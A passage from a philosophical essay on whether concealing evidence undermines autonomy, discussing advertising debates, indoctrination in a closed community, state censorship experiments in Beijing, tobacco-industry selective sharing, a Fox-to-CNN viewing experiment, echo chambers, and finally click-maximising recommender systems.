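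Other philosophers think that some things are worth wanting regardless of anyone's attitude to them. Friendship might be good for a hermit who doesn't want it. If so, desires can track value much as beliefs track truth, and the tracking score could measure how much more likely a person is to want worthwhile things than worthless ones. Her evidence about value might come from her own experience, from argument, or from people who have lived in different ways. Suppose a father thinks friendship is a distraction, and hides from his son how much happier an uncle became after making friends. On this view, he is concealing evidence against the desire for solitude, and not just evidence about how to achieve solitude.

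Even if there are such facts about value, it is hard to check who knows them. Turner and colleagues could compare the journals with the FDA's files, but nobody keeps a record of which lives are worth living. This should make people more reluctant to hide the testimony of those who chose differently. The father may be sure that he knows best, but if he is wrong, he has hidden some of the evidence that would show it.

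If nothing is worth wanting independently of people's attitudes, desires have no independent value to track. The nearest substitute is what a person would want if she were fully informed. Her desire would then be mistaken, in a sense, if it depended on her ignorance.

### Brandt's test

In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by having a person repeatedly call to mind the facts that bear on it, as vividly as possible and at times when they could affect it. She uses only facts supported by the science of her day and by publicly available evidence, and nobody may sway her with praise, rewards or threats. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process and irrational if it would fade.

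Suppose a student wants to be a barrister because he imagines himself winning dramatic trials. Hearing once that the job is mostly paperwork may not change a desire built up by years of watching television. Under Brandt's test, he must repeatedly imagine the paperwork, the delays and the lost cases. If he still wants to be a barrister, his desire passes the test. Because the test uses repetition, it might undo some desires that repeated association created.

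It also defines "evidence against a desire" as facts that would weaken the desire if the person dwelt on them. But this has several problems.

- A desire may survive only because it is so deeply rooted. A woman whose parents praised her only when she won may still crave winning after years of thinking about how little it gives her. The test counts her craving as rational, so a manipulator could make a desire pass by instilling it thoroughly enough.
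- A desire may fade for a bad reason. Vividly imagining what happens in people's stomachs could put someone off dinner with friends, but it is no reason to eat alone.
- Nobody could take in all the relevant facts. To know what it is like to be a nun and what it is like to be a mother, a woman might have to live both lives, and living one first could change how she felt about the other.
- A fully informed person would want different things because she was fully informed. She would have no use for a guidebook, for example, but this doesn't mean that an ordinary tourist is wrong to want one. One remedy is to ask what the informed person would want the tourist to want.

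A more modest test is enough to judge a particular influence. We can ask whether the person would keep the desire after learning what the influencer hid and having time to think about it. For the asthmatic buyer, we only have to add one fact about a factory, without imagining that he knows everything. The test also excludes the facts about digestion if we count only facts that a person would *reasonably* hold against the desire, as the definition of contrary evidence already requires. The problem of deeply rooted desires remains, because someone may have shaped what a person finds reasonable.

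### Do advertisers create the desires they satisfy?

In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants that their goods satisfy. He called this the dependence effect, because wants depend on the process that satisfies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his comparison of the consumer to a man assailed by demons that gave him a passion "sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware". If Galbraith was right, a company can't justify making shirts just by saying that people want them.

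Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961), associating him with a long line of critics of free enterprise who had denied that scarcity was a real problem. His main argument, as Arrington reports in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, was that people learn most of their wants from others. If this made a want less their own, people's love of music, art or knowledge would not be their own, and they would be left with little more than desires for food, shelter and sex.

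Hayek was right that a desire can be a person's own even if somebody else caused it. But some ways of acquiring a desire are better than others. If a friend plays a woman a record, she can listen and decide whether she likes it. If the friend instead makes her feel that only stupid people dislike it, she might want the record without listening to it properly.

In 1982, Arrington agreed with Hayek and defended advertisers further. In one of his examples, he sees a commercial for a hair dye called Grecian Formula 16, suddenly wants to look young again, and rushes out to buy a bottle for his beard. The commercial caused the desire, but he is content to have it, so by Frankfurt's standard it is his own. He thinks this applies to most desires that advertising produces, and points out that he often buys the same product again without regret. He disowns his desire for a steak sauce whose irritating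 commercial has stuck in his mind, but considers such cases exceptions.

In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), Crisp replied that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and removes the possibility of decision. As Aylsworth sets out the argument, most people strongly desire not to be manipulated without knowing it, so a want produced this way always conflicts with at least one of their desires about their own desires, even if they are otherwise happy with it. And if an advertisement sells cola by appealing to an unconscious wish for youth, the buyer can't weigh that wish when deciding what to drink.

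They also disagreed about control. Arrington held that one person controls another only if he intends to supply every condition for her action that isn't already in place. Advertisers usually don't, because they rely on wants that people already have, such as a wish for adventure or prestige. Crisp objected that, on this view, an evil genius who used mind control to make someone dance a jig would not be controlling the victim, as long as the method exploited a desire the victim already had. Crisp's objection seems right. The adviser also relies on his patient's existing wish to get well, and this hardly shows that he leaves the decision to her.

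Crisp's argument about unwanted manipulation is less convincing, because people don't object to every such influence. Aylsworth cites Andrew Sneddon's example of a benevolent neuroscientist who helps a woman keep to her plan of drinking more tea, which might delight her. Aylsworth therefore adopts Christman's historical test and argues that advertisers who manipulate desires act wrongly only if they do so in ways or for ends that the audience would not accept. This is a better test for association than asking what the advertiser concealed. Many people would accept a poster that made them want to exercise, but not one that made them want to gamble.

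However, advertising may also influence what people are willing to accept. Richard Lippke argues that it promotes a whole way of life built on buying things, so consumers unsurprisingly approve of the wants it gives them. Sneddon similarly worries that it makes people less able to imagine other ways of living. Anne Cunningham replies that this view sets the standard for autonomy too high, because almost any ideology, including Catholicism, would then undermine autonomy. Aylsworth defends Sneddon, arguing that autonomy may require only the ability to question one's basic commitments, not constant questioning, and that a person can adopt an ideology autonomously.

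David Braybrooke raised an objection closer to the proposal about concealed evidence. He argued that a consumer who says "I want this" may be wrong about what he wants, because he might want something different if he had better information and more options, and if advertisers hadn't mixed up his wish for a car with his wish for sex. Arrington called this empty, because every desire would be different if we and the world were different. For example, we wouldn't want shelter in a tropical paradise, or youth if we were immortal.

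But Arrington's examples change the person's situation, whereas better information changes only what he knows about it. A man who learns that a car's brakes often fail still needs to get to work. If he stops wanting the car, we can fairly say that his desire depended on ignorance. Arrington's reply is stronger against the claim about options, because a consumer who could buy cars that nobody makes really would be in a different situation.

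Repetition in advertising can itself be evidence. Arrington reports the economist Philip Nelson's argument that it doesn't pay to advertise a bad product heavily. Suppose a company spends $5 on advertising for each new customer and makes $3 on each sale. It makes $7 on a customer who likes the product and buys it four times, but loses $2 on one who dislikes it and buys it only once. Seeing a brand everywhere is therefore some reason to expect it to be good, even if the advertisements contain nothing but music and sunsets.

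Nelson's argument works for steak sauce, which customers can judge at the first meal, but not for a pill that is supposed to prevent an illness thirty years later. People who buy a useless pill can't tell that it's useless, so they have no reason to stop buying it. The company can therefore profit from advertising it as heavily as a pill that works, and has a strong reason to hide a trial showing that it does nothing.

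How much advertising shapes desires is also an empirical question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Phillips has collected a large body of evidence that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its power. If he is right, people can usually resist a single commercial, but this would not answer Lippke's worry about the effect of thousands over a lifetime.

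### A child in a closed community

Advertisers compete with each other and with everything else in a person's life, but some people grow up with far fewer influences. Suppose Ruth grows up in a remote religious community. Of the twenty people who have left it in her lifetime, twelve are content with their new lives, five are unhappy but have stayed away, and three came back miserable. The elders destroy any letters from those who left, and never mention them. They tell Ruth that people can't be happy outside, and the three who came back don't talk about their time away. At eighteen she wants to stay, marry and bring up children there. She has thought about it, and she is glad that this is what she wants.

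The elders have hidden evidence about the consequences of leaving, since Ruth has no idea that twelve people are happy outside. They have also hidden alternatives. One of the twelve became a vet, and Ruth, who loves animals, doesn't know that a woman from her community could do that. But part of her attachment comes from the evening singing and her neighbours' affection, much as most people come to love their homes, and nobody needed to conceal anything to produce it.

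To test how much the concealment explains Ruth's desire, we could imagine giving her the letters and a few months to think. But if the elders have taught her that everyone who leaves becomes a liar, she may dismiss every letter. Lopez (2013), in *The Nature of Indoctrination and Its Role in a Proper Education*, argues that indoctrination concerns values at least as much as beliefs, and that successful indoctrination shapes in advance how a person approaches evidence. The elders could then stop destroying letters without changing Ruth's desire, and a test that checks only for hidden facts would detect no problem with that desire.

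In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett (2015) explains what Ruth may lack without relying on a theory of correct desires. He describes social autonomy, the freedom of not being subject to other people's wills. Someone who gets a person to do something does not subject her to his will if she can understand what he intends and how he plans to achieve it, and would not reject his intention if she knew about it. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit is not subject to the hypnotist's will, even though hypnosis isn't rational persuasion.

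In Garnett's view, subjection is greater the more strongly the person would reject the influencer's intention, the more the influence raises the probability that she will do what the influencer intends, and the more specific that intention is. The elders' intention is quite specific, since they want Ruth to stay and marry within the community. If 95 out of 100 children like her stay now, but only 60 would stay after an open upbringing, the elders' methods greatly raise the probability that she will stay. It is harder to say whether she would reject their intention, because she might answer that they were right to protect her. Garnett allows for this by counting her acceptance only if it isn't itself a result of subjection.

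Garnett's account doesn't always favour exposing people to evidence. Suppose a religious fundamentalist cares more about keeping her faith than about following the evidence. Garnett thinks that forcing atheist arguments on her would subject her to a foreign will, however rational the arguments were. By this standard, an outsider who read the letters to Ruth through a loudspeaker might interfere with her freedom too. The outsider could avoid this by leaving the letters at the nearest post office and telling her they were there.

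### When a conclusion costs too much

Ruth may be unable to use the letters even if she reads them with an open mind. Suppose she knows her mother will never speak to her again if she decides that the people who left were right. She can follow the arguments but can hardly bear to reach that conclusion.

Pérez de Calleja (2019) argues in *Autonomy and Indoctrination* that the main theories of autonomy overlook this kind of influence. The argument draws on research into how ISIS recruited young people. Recruits often reason a great deal before adopting their new views, and endorse them on reflection. Pérez de Calleja thinks they still don't govern themselves in adopting even the first of these views. On this view, autonomy needs a condition about a person's emotional state and the people she depends on emotionally, because her emotional needs may limit which conclusions her reasoning can reach.

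Pérez de Calleja offers only a tentative sketch of this condition, which is hard to state without ruling out ordinary love. Autonomy can't require people to be emotionally independent of their families, and Pérez de Calleja doesn't think it does. A plausible test is whether affection depends on agreement. If Ruth's mother would be heartbroken but would still write to her, Ruth has a painful reason to stay, which she can weigh against her other reasons. But if her mother would cut her off merely for *thinking* the others were right, that threat interferes with the weighing itself.

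A child can also suffer from too little affection. *The Aims of Upbringing, Reasonable Affect, and Parental Rights* discusses the philosopher of education Paul Hirst, who criticised his own upbringing. Hirst thought that indoctrination at least limits how much people consider what fundamentally justifies their beliefs. The article focuses more on his emotional deprivation, and argues that children plausibly have a right to certain kinds of emotional experience. On that view, his parents could have wronged him even if they had shown him every argument against their religion.

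### Values instilled before consent

Someone might object that Ruth's case is not special, because every child acquires values before she can consent to them. Parents who teach a four-year-old to be kind don't first present the case for cruelty, and no child chooses her first language, her first stories or the people she loves. Lopez goes further and argues that indoctrination is the only way to prepare people for a meaningful life, and that institutional education is inherently indoctrinative. If he is right, it seems that anyone who criticizes the elders must also condemn every parent and school.

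Garnett answers that social autonomy comes in degrees. Children are subject to the wills of adults, which is justified when it is in the children's interests. The important question is whether they are still subject to those wills when they grow up. He compares two imaginary schools. Indoctrination High teaches beliefs and values as a rigid system that no evidence can shake. Enlightened College teaches them provisionally, and gives pupils both the ability and the wish to question them. Both schools influence pupils without their consent, but the College's teachers want pupils to believe whatever is true, a much less specific aim than belief in a fixed list of doctrines. These teachers also can't reliably predict what their pupils will think at forty.

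Unpredictability isn't enough for a good upbringing, which also has to leave people able to respond to what they find out. Garnett imagines a teacher who implants devices that give pupils random beliefs. The pupils would be largely independent of their teacher's will, but they would be irrational and their lives would go badly.

Some instilled values make a person harder to control later. In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett defines autonomy in general as how difficult it is for others to subject a person to their wills, and argues that a sense of one's own worth and the capacity for critical reflection both make this harder. Ruth couldn't have consented at three to acquiring these qualities, but she would have been freer at eighteen if the elders had encouraged them.

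Teaching by repetition isn't always indoctrination, either. Pérez de Calleja points out that people don't normally call it indoctrination when a student learns chemistry from a teacher without examining it critically. Ishtiyaque Haji argues that conditioning a child to deliberate in a certain way doesn't undermine her autonomy if she can later notice the habit, reflect on it and resist it. Pérez de Calleja is not persuaded, because the child acquired the habit without assessing it. Haji's condition still seems useful for comparing upbringings, as long as being able to resist means more than being intelligent enough to. Ruth is intelligent enough to question what she learned, but she has no letters to prompt her and may lose her mother if she does.

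The same standard applies to liberal parents. A secular couple who made sure that their son never heard a religious person explain what her faith meant to her would be concealing evidence from him, even if they praised open-mindedness. But parents don't have to keep every value open to question. A man who never reconsiders whether to love his brother isn't less autonomous, as long as he could respond if he learned that his brother had been stealing from him.

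Ruth's age also matters. The elders might reasonably say that some of the letters would have frightened her at six, but they can't say this when she is eighteen and about to marry. If a letter first reaches her at thirty, she may have to choose between the life it describes and her own children.

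## What happens when states, industries or news media control the evidence?

Ruth's elders could decide what she learned because they ran the only community she knew. A government, an industry or a television network can have similar control over what millions of people learn, even if those people have never met anyone who works for it.

When a state, industry or news outlet controls the evidence, friends who all depend on it can no longer correct one another. Suppose the adviser's patient has ten friends with the same illness, each with a different adviser and a 20% chance of hearing about the failed trials. If those chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one friend will hear and can warn the others. But if all ten rely on one newspaper, which has a 20% chance of reporting the failures, the chance that any of them will hear is only 20%, however much they talk. They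 may even find it reassuring that they agree, although their agreement is only evidence that they read the same paper.

A state, industry or news organization that controls much of the evidence can also hide that it does so. For example, a government that bans a book can also ban news of the ban. A patient who distrusts one adviser can ask another, but someone whose schools, newspapers and broadcasters all leave out the same events has no other account to compare with theirs. Even people who notice the omissions are harmed, because they live under governments that others chose or tolerated on the basis of filtered evidence.

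### Epistemic domination

In *On Epistemic Domination*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), the philosopher Keith Harris writes that one party epistemically dominates another when it can control the evidence available to the other, but not vice versa. This domination comes in degrees. Parents have a great deal of it over small children and less as the children grow up. A television presenter has some over his audience, but viewers can easily change the channel. An authoritarian state has much more, because it can both push evidence at people and cut them off from other sources.

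Harris thinks the power to control someone's evidence is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it. Suppose one man owns every newspaper in a town and has never interfered with a story. He still dominates his readers, because they would have no way of knowing if he started. It is less clear that they have lost any autonomy so far, because their beliefs still depend on what happened and on their own assessment of honest reports. But like Mele's king if his staff were kind, they are well informed only as long as someone else wants them to be.

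Domination can't be wrong in itself, because some of it is almost inevitable. Specialists control much of the evidence that everyone else has about their subjects, and teachers and parents often use their control well. Harris adds that worrying about domination can turn into paranoia. Some people who reject climate science imagine scientists as a single group that adjusts the data to suit its shared interests. Harris expects that more openness about data and about how much scientists' interests diverge would make such suspicions less common.

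Someone with this power can also do damage by flooding people with misleading evidence against a scientific claim. A person who still believes the claim may then have less justification for believing it. When several powerful parties push evidence in different directions, people may no longer know whom to trust, and some propagandists aim for this. Flooding resembles the speech that buries a few important figures under hundreds of others, but it can work even if everyone can find the better evidence, because they can't tell that it is better.

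### Censorship by inconvenience

Outright censorship bans publications, blocks websites and punishes people who pass on forbidden news, but people notice it and wonder what they are missing. Harris says some states therefore prefer porous censorship, which relies on inconvenience and distraction. A page might take a minute to load, or a flood of cheerful posts might push an awkward story out of sight. Anyone determined to read the story still can. But someone who doesn't know the story matters has no reason to wait, so the inconvenience mainly stops people who are only mildly curious.

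According to *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that the Chinese government takes advantage of low demand for uncensored news, for example by slowing connections, and focuses on the gatekeepers of information instead of individual readers. Domestic news outlets censor themselves or follow orders. The Great Firewall, which has operated since 2003, blocks many foreign websites, including nine of the world's twenty most visited news sites at the time of the study. Yet software to bypass it cost at most about $25 a month, and no law explicitly regulated its use when the study began. The government sometimes disabled the cheaper services, for example during the annual March meeting of the People's Congress, but left them alone for most of the year. Only about 3% of internet users regularly bought such software.

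Blocking something that people already value can backfire. When China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got software to bypass the block, then visited other blocked sites for the first time.

### The Beijing experiment

Chen and Yang wanted to know what would happen if censorship became still easier to avoid. In November 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already used software to get round the firewall, and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups:

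| | No encouragement | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| No free access | 185 students | 328 students |
| Free access for 18 months | 313 students | 650 students |

Students given free access received a subscription to one of the best services available, which took less than a minute to set up. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from that of Chinese outlets. For the next two, they could take four quizzes and earn $2.50 on each for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The group with encouragement but no free access was a check on whether the encouragement itself changed students' opinions.

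Access alone had very little effect. Only 55% of the students who received the software without encouragement activated it, whereas 86% of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated that within a week. Those who activated the software used Google, YouTube and Facebook but spent almost no time on foreign news.

The quizzes changed what students read, but the newsletters made little difference. During the quiz period, encouraged students who had activated the software spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. After the payments stopped, the encouraged group as a whole still spent 3.4 minutes a week more there than the group with access alone. For comparison, the newspaper's paying American subscribers averaged only 12.9 minutes a week. When the subscription ran out, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it, and 52% planned to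 keep some form of uncensored access.

By the end, they could also answer, on average, 0.9 more of seven questions about recent censored events. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than that of students who had not read the foreign news. On all of Chen and Yang's measures combined, the median encouraged student moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile of the whole sample.

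The students did not necessarily move towards the truth on every question. In April 2017, when the Shanghai stock index stood at 3,155, they predicted that it would end the year at about 3,046. It ended at 3,307. They also became too optimistic about American growth. Chen and Yang say that they have no independent standard of truth for most of their measures. The quizzes are better evidence than the attitude measures because they had correct answers. Students also had to choose to read, so the results may partly reflect the outlet's outlook as well as its facts.

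Fear seems to explain little of why students with free access did not use it. When Chen and Yang asked whether students completely trusted the central government, about 69% said no, and a method that concealed individual answers gave almost the same figure. Ignorance of the filter doesn't explain it either, since more than 99% knew that China censors the internet. Students seem to have underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news, and those who read it came to value it more. Yang, who grew up in China, said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that a generation raised on a blocked internet may have little demand for anything else.

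Unlike Milgrom's sceptical buyer, who knows what a seller could have disclosed, the students knew that the state withheld something but not whether it was worth an evening's reading. Their interest lasted after the payments ended, so their earlier indifference probably depended partly on not having seen what they were missing, although Chen and Yang can't rule out other explanations, such as habit. The lasting interest weakens a possible defence of the government, that the students simply preferred other things and nobody should overrule them.

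Students learned only a little censored news from their roommates. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that this effect is too small to spread censored news through the student population unless many more students start reading foreign news. They also calculate that encouraging every student to read it would have been enough to inform nearly all of them. Their participants were elite students, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey, so these estimates may not hold for the rest of the country.

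### The tobacco companies' selection

An industry usually can't stop a newspaper from publishing, but it can add to what people read. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the most widely circulated publication in the world, reported that cigarettes caused cancer. A year later, after researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of six American tobacco companies met to plan a response. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, describe what followed, drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The companies set up a research committee led by a prominent geneticist. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to the industry and cast doubt on the rest, although the companies' own scientists had already found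 a link between smoking and disease.

Weatherall and colleagues distinguish two parts of this strategy. In selective sharing, the industry promotes favourable results that independent scientists have produced. In biased production, it pays for research and publishes only what suits it, as happened with some drug trials. Neither requires anyone to fake data. The committee also supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His findings were useful to companies that wanted people to think about causes of cancer other than cigarettes.

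It is hard to tell from history alone how much the strategy achieved, because smoking was part of everyday life, even for doctors and legislators, and the industry also gave politicians a lot of money. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a computer model to test whether selective sharing could mislead people by itself.

### How honest results can mislead policymakers

In a medical version of the model, which is simulated in rounds, scientists know that an old treatment works for 50% of patients. A new one works for 55%, but they know only that it is slightly better or slightly worse.

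1. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence in the new treatment. Those who think it is better try it on some patients. The others stay with the old one and learn nothing new.
2. Scientists report all their results honestly to the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule.
3. Policymakers do no research. They start out sceptical, with an average confidence of 25% in the new treatment, and each hears directly from some of the scientists.
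4. A propagandist sees every result. He passes on to all the policymakers only those that happen to favour the old treatment.
5. The policymakers update on everything they have heard, and the next round begins.

Weatherall and colleagues ran this simulation a thousand times for each combination of settings. In many of the runs where the scientists correctly agreed that the new treatment was better, the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse.

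Suppose all 20 scientists try the new treatment on 10 patients each. On average, about ten studies favour it, five are ties, and five favour the old treatment by chance. A policymaker who hears directly from half the scientists gets a fair sample, which typically multiplies her odds that the new treatment is better by about 7. The propagandist then sends her the five unfavourable studies, which typically divide those odds by about 24. Her confidence in the new treatment falls from 25% to about 9% after one round and 1% after three.

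This calculation counts a study twice if she hears about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. The table shows her typical confidence after three rounds, with and without this double counting.

| Scientists she hears from | No propagandist | Propagandist, repeats counted | Propagandist, repeats ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 87% | under 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 of 20 | 99% | 1% | 54% |
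| All 20 | over 99.9% | 80% | over 99.9% |

Weatherall and colleagues kept the double counting because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed it, they found similar patterns, but the propagandist was less effective. In the worked example, double counting makes a large difference for someone who hears from half the scientists, but almost none for someone who hears from a quarter of them.

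The policymakers are also less rational than they may appear, because they apply Bayes' rule correctly but treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample, as the naive patient does with her adviser's. If they knew how he chose the studies, they could correct for the bias. Weatherall and colleagues mention this possibility but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

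Larger studies and larger benefits from the new treatment both protect policymakers, because fewer studies then point the wrong way by chance. More scientists don't generally help if policymakers still listen to the same number of them, since the extra scientists also produce more misleading results for the propagandist to collect. He also gains from a long scientific debate if his results outweigh the ones policymakers hear directly.

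If he has to pay for his own research, small studies serve him best. A single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the new treatment and leave him with nothing to publish. For the same money, he could run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which the treatment fails. Selective sharing is often better, because it costs less and nobody can dismiss the results as the industry's own.

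A company can also fund independent scientists whose methods already tend to produce the results it wants. Weatherall and colleagues describe heart drugs that looked successful in early studies because they reduced irregular heartbeats. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs substantially increased them. The industry had funded only the first kind of study, so, like the prosecutor who designs his investigation, it didn't need to hide results of the second kind.

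In the model, policymakers hear some of the contrary evidence from scientists, and in the 1950s anyone could read about the mice. The propagandist conceals contrary evidence by leaving it out of everything he sends, but he doesn't control what people learn from other sources. He succeeds because people have limited time, and he can fill more of it than the scientists do. If systematic concealment reduces autonomy only when it removes evidence altogether, the proposal doesn't cover this case. It seems better to ask, as with the buried figures in the speech, whether the filtering leaves people able to weigh the contrary evidence.

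### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

News networks choose what to report. Because viewers choose which network to watch, it is hard to tell whether Fox News makes people conservative or conservatives choose to watch Fox News. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, avoided this problem by paying regular Fox viewers to change channels.

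The researchers used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that the 763 participants were overwhelmingly very conservative and watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. All had said they were willing to be paid to watch CNN. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the researchers randomly chose 304 of them and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN from 31 August to 25 September 2020. The other 459 received no offer. Those offered payment watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The researchers quizzed them on the programmes to check that they were watching, and they answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

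CNN concentrated on the severity of the COVID-19 pandemic and President Trump's handling of it, while Fox concentrated on racial protests and gave viewers little idea that infection rates were much higher in the United States than elsewhere. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering". They found it on both networks. For example, CNN was far less likely than Fox to cover Trump's success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalise relations.

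Three days after the payments ended, the CNN group was 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better. They were also 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They rated Trump about 3 points lower on a warmth scale, and disagreed more strongly with the statement that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. But their opinion of CNN didn't improve, and the researchers detected no effect on how they voted.

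Two months later, most participants had gone back to their old viewing habits and opinions had largely returned to what they were. Kalla describes the later data as inconclusive, so some small effects may have survived. In Beijing, by contrast, many students kept reading foreign news for a year after the payments stopped. This may be because the students came to trust the new source more, whereas the Fox viewers came to trust Fox less without trusting CNN any more. That is only a guess, since the experiments also differed in length, country and age group.

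The experiment shows that some of the Fox viewers' opinions had depended on what Fox left out. The viewers swapped one partial selection of news for another, and their increased support for voting by mail is not evidence that they were better informed. Broockman and Kalla are most concerned about accountability. Voters can't punish a politician for a failure, or reward him for a success, if they never hear of it. Politicians then have less reason to do well, and everyone is worse off, including those who watch neither network.

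### Missing voices and discredited voices

The committed partisans in this experiment believed some of what a hostile network told them, though many researchers had expected them to reject it all. This suggests that some of their ignorance was due simply to what they had not heard. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes this problem, which he calls an epistemic bubble, from the more stubborn problem of an echo chamber. A bubble leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident, while an echo chamber actively excludes and discredits them. Someone whose friends all happen to vote the same way may be in a bubble. Ruth is in an echo chamber if the elders have taught her that everyone who leaves becomes a liar.

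Nguyen argues that exposure to evidence can shatter a bubble but may make an echo chamber stronger. In a bubble, people lack information but can recognise good evidence when they meet it. In an echo chamber, they have learned to distrust the people who offer it. Suppose a radio host tells his audience that the newspapers will soon attack him because he exposes their lies. One listener is 50% sure that he is honest. She thinks that an attack is 90% likely if he is, and 60% likely if he isn't. When the newspapers accurately report that he has taken bribes, she gives no weight to the details, because she expects newspapers to lie. But he predicted the attack, so her confidence in his honesty rises:

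(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6, or 60%.

She has reasoned correctly from what she believes about newspapers. Nguyen similarly argues that a person in an echo chamber may act with epistemic virtue and still go wrong. To escape, she may need a "radical rebooting" of her beliefs, because her mistake about whom to trust affects how she treats everything else. A report from someone she already trusts might help more than another newspaper would.

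Exposure can sometimes repair distrust, however. Peterson and Kagalwala argue in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* that partisans dislike the other side's media partly because they rarely see it and have inaccurate stereotypes about it, so contact that challenges those stereotypes can improve their opinion. The Fox experiment partly supports both views. Participants had heard Trump attack CNN for years, and a month of watching it didn't make them like it. Yet they learned from it, perhaps because they had to pay attention to pass the quizzes. Evidently, their distrust was weaker than in Nguyen's typical case, or they distrusted CNN's motives more than its facts.

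Distrust is sometimes justified, since someone who ignores a website that sells fake cancer cures is probably right to. Some philosophers conclude that bubbles and echo chambers can be harmless or even useful if they keep out the right things. *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* (2022) argues that they are always epistemically problematic, and that anyone in one should try to get out. This argument is most convincing when people can't check what their group keeps out. A doctor may warn a patient against the website and explain how to verify the warning, but the radio host's audience has no comparable way to find out that the newspapers are right about him.

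Echo chambers are also a problem for the proposal about concealed evidence, because the host doesn't have to keep any newspaper from his listeners. A defender could answer that the host hides evidence of the newspapers' reliability, such as the many stories they got right. That is often true, since discrediting a good source usually involves hiding its record. But if the listeners could easily look up the record and their distrust stops them caring about it, the host has concealed no evidence but has still made them less able to respond to it.

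### When nobody intends the concealment

The radio host and the tobacco companies knew what effect they wanted, but in many other cases nobody intends the effect. Suppose 20 teams test whether a food additive causes headaches. It doesn't, but one team finds a link by chance. Most of the others don't write up their results, because they need striking papers to get jobs. An editor rejects the few dull papers that arrive, and a journalist reports the only surprising one. Readers hear only of the study that found a link, even though nobody lied to them or wanted them to worry about the additive.

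The editor doesn't care which side wins and would publish a striking finding for either. But her preference for striking findings still filters the evidence in one direction, because a study that finds no effect always counts against the claim that there is one.

Even an effort to be fair can make people's beliefs less accurate. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues tested a similar rule by replacing the propagandist with an honest journalist, who was the policymakers' only source. Each round, the journalist reported one result favoring the new treatment and one favoring the old. Policymakers still reached the truth whenever the scientists did, but their beliefs were never more accurate than if they had seen two random results or all the results, and were often much less accurate. Oreskes and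 Conway argue that the tobacco industry used the American rule to insist on coverage of research it liked.

Neither the editor nor the journalist conceals anything, because neither leaves evidence out in order to affect what people believe. The readers may still be in much the same position as the adviser's patient, because the editor will keep leaving out dull results. A filter can therefore make false beliefs harder to correct and reduce people's control over what they do, even if no one intends it.

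Intent matters more for blame. It would be unfair to treat a young scientist who leaves a null result unpublished as guilty of a smaller version of what tobacco executives did. She may know that such results go missing, but writing hers up could lose her a job and would barely change the published record. A university that judges scientists by how many papers they publish, or a funder that splits its money among many tiny studies, can change much more at less risk to itself. Once it knows what its rules do, it is negligent, even though it hasn't concealed evidence, and it can't excuse the rules by saying that nobody meant to mislead. The same reasoning applies whether people or automated systems filter the evidence.

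Audiences also have some responsibility. Chen and Yang cite research that attributes much of American newspapers' political slant to their readers' preferences. If readers cancel their subscriptions whenever a paper embarrasses their party, an editor who wants to keep her job will learn to leave out such stories. No single reader can do much about this, but each can at least avoid punishing a paper for an accurate story.

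Someone who exploits a filter that others created unintentionally is in a different position. The propagandist in the model doesn't cause scientists to run small studies, but he knows which results are flukes and chooses them for that reason. The scientists made his work easier, but that doesn't make him less responsible.

Weatherall and colleagues recommend giving scientists more credit for large studies, even those that find no effect, and funding a few large studies instead of many small ones. Scientists could also combine small studies before publishing them, which would make it harder for a propagandist to pick out the ones with misleading results.

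## How does the distinction apply to recommender systems and AI assistants?

A recommender system is software that chooses what someone sees next on a social network, a video site or an online shop. It can filter evidence as thoroughly as the adviser does, even if nobody decided which evidence to hide. Suppose a health website uses one to pick articles about drugs, and the engineers have set it to maximise clicks. Patients click on 12% of the reports of favourable trials they see, but on only 4% of the reports of unfavourable ones, because they hope the drugs will help them. The system soon shows them hardly any reports of unfavourable trials. A patient who relies on the site then gets much the same evidence as the adviser would have given her, even if the engineers have never read an article about drugs.

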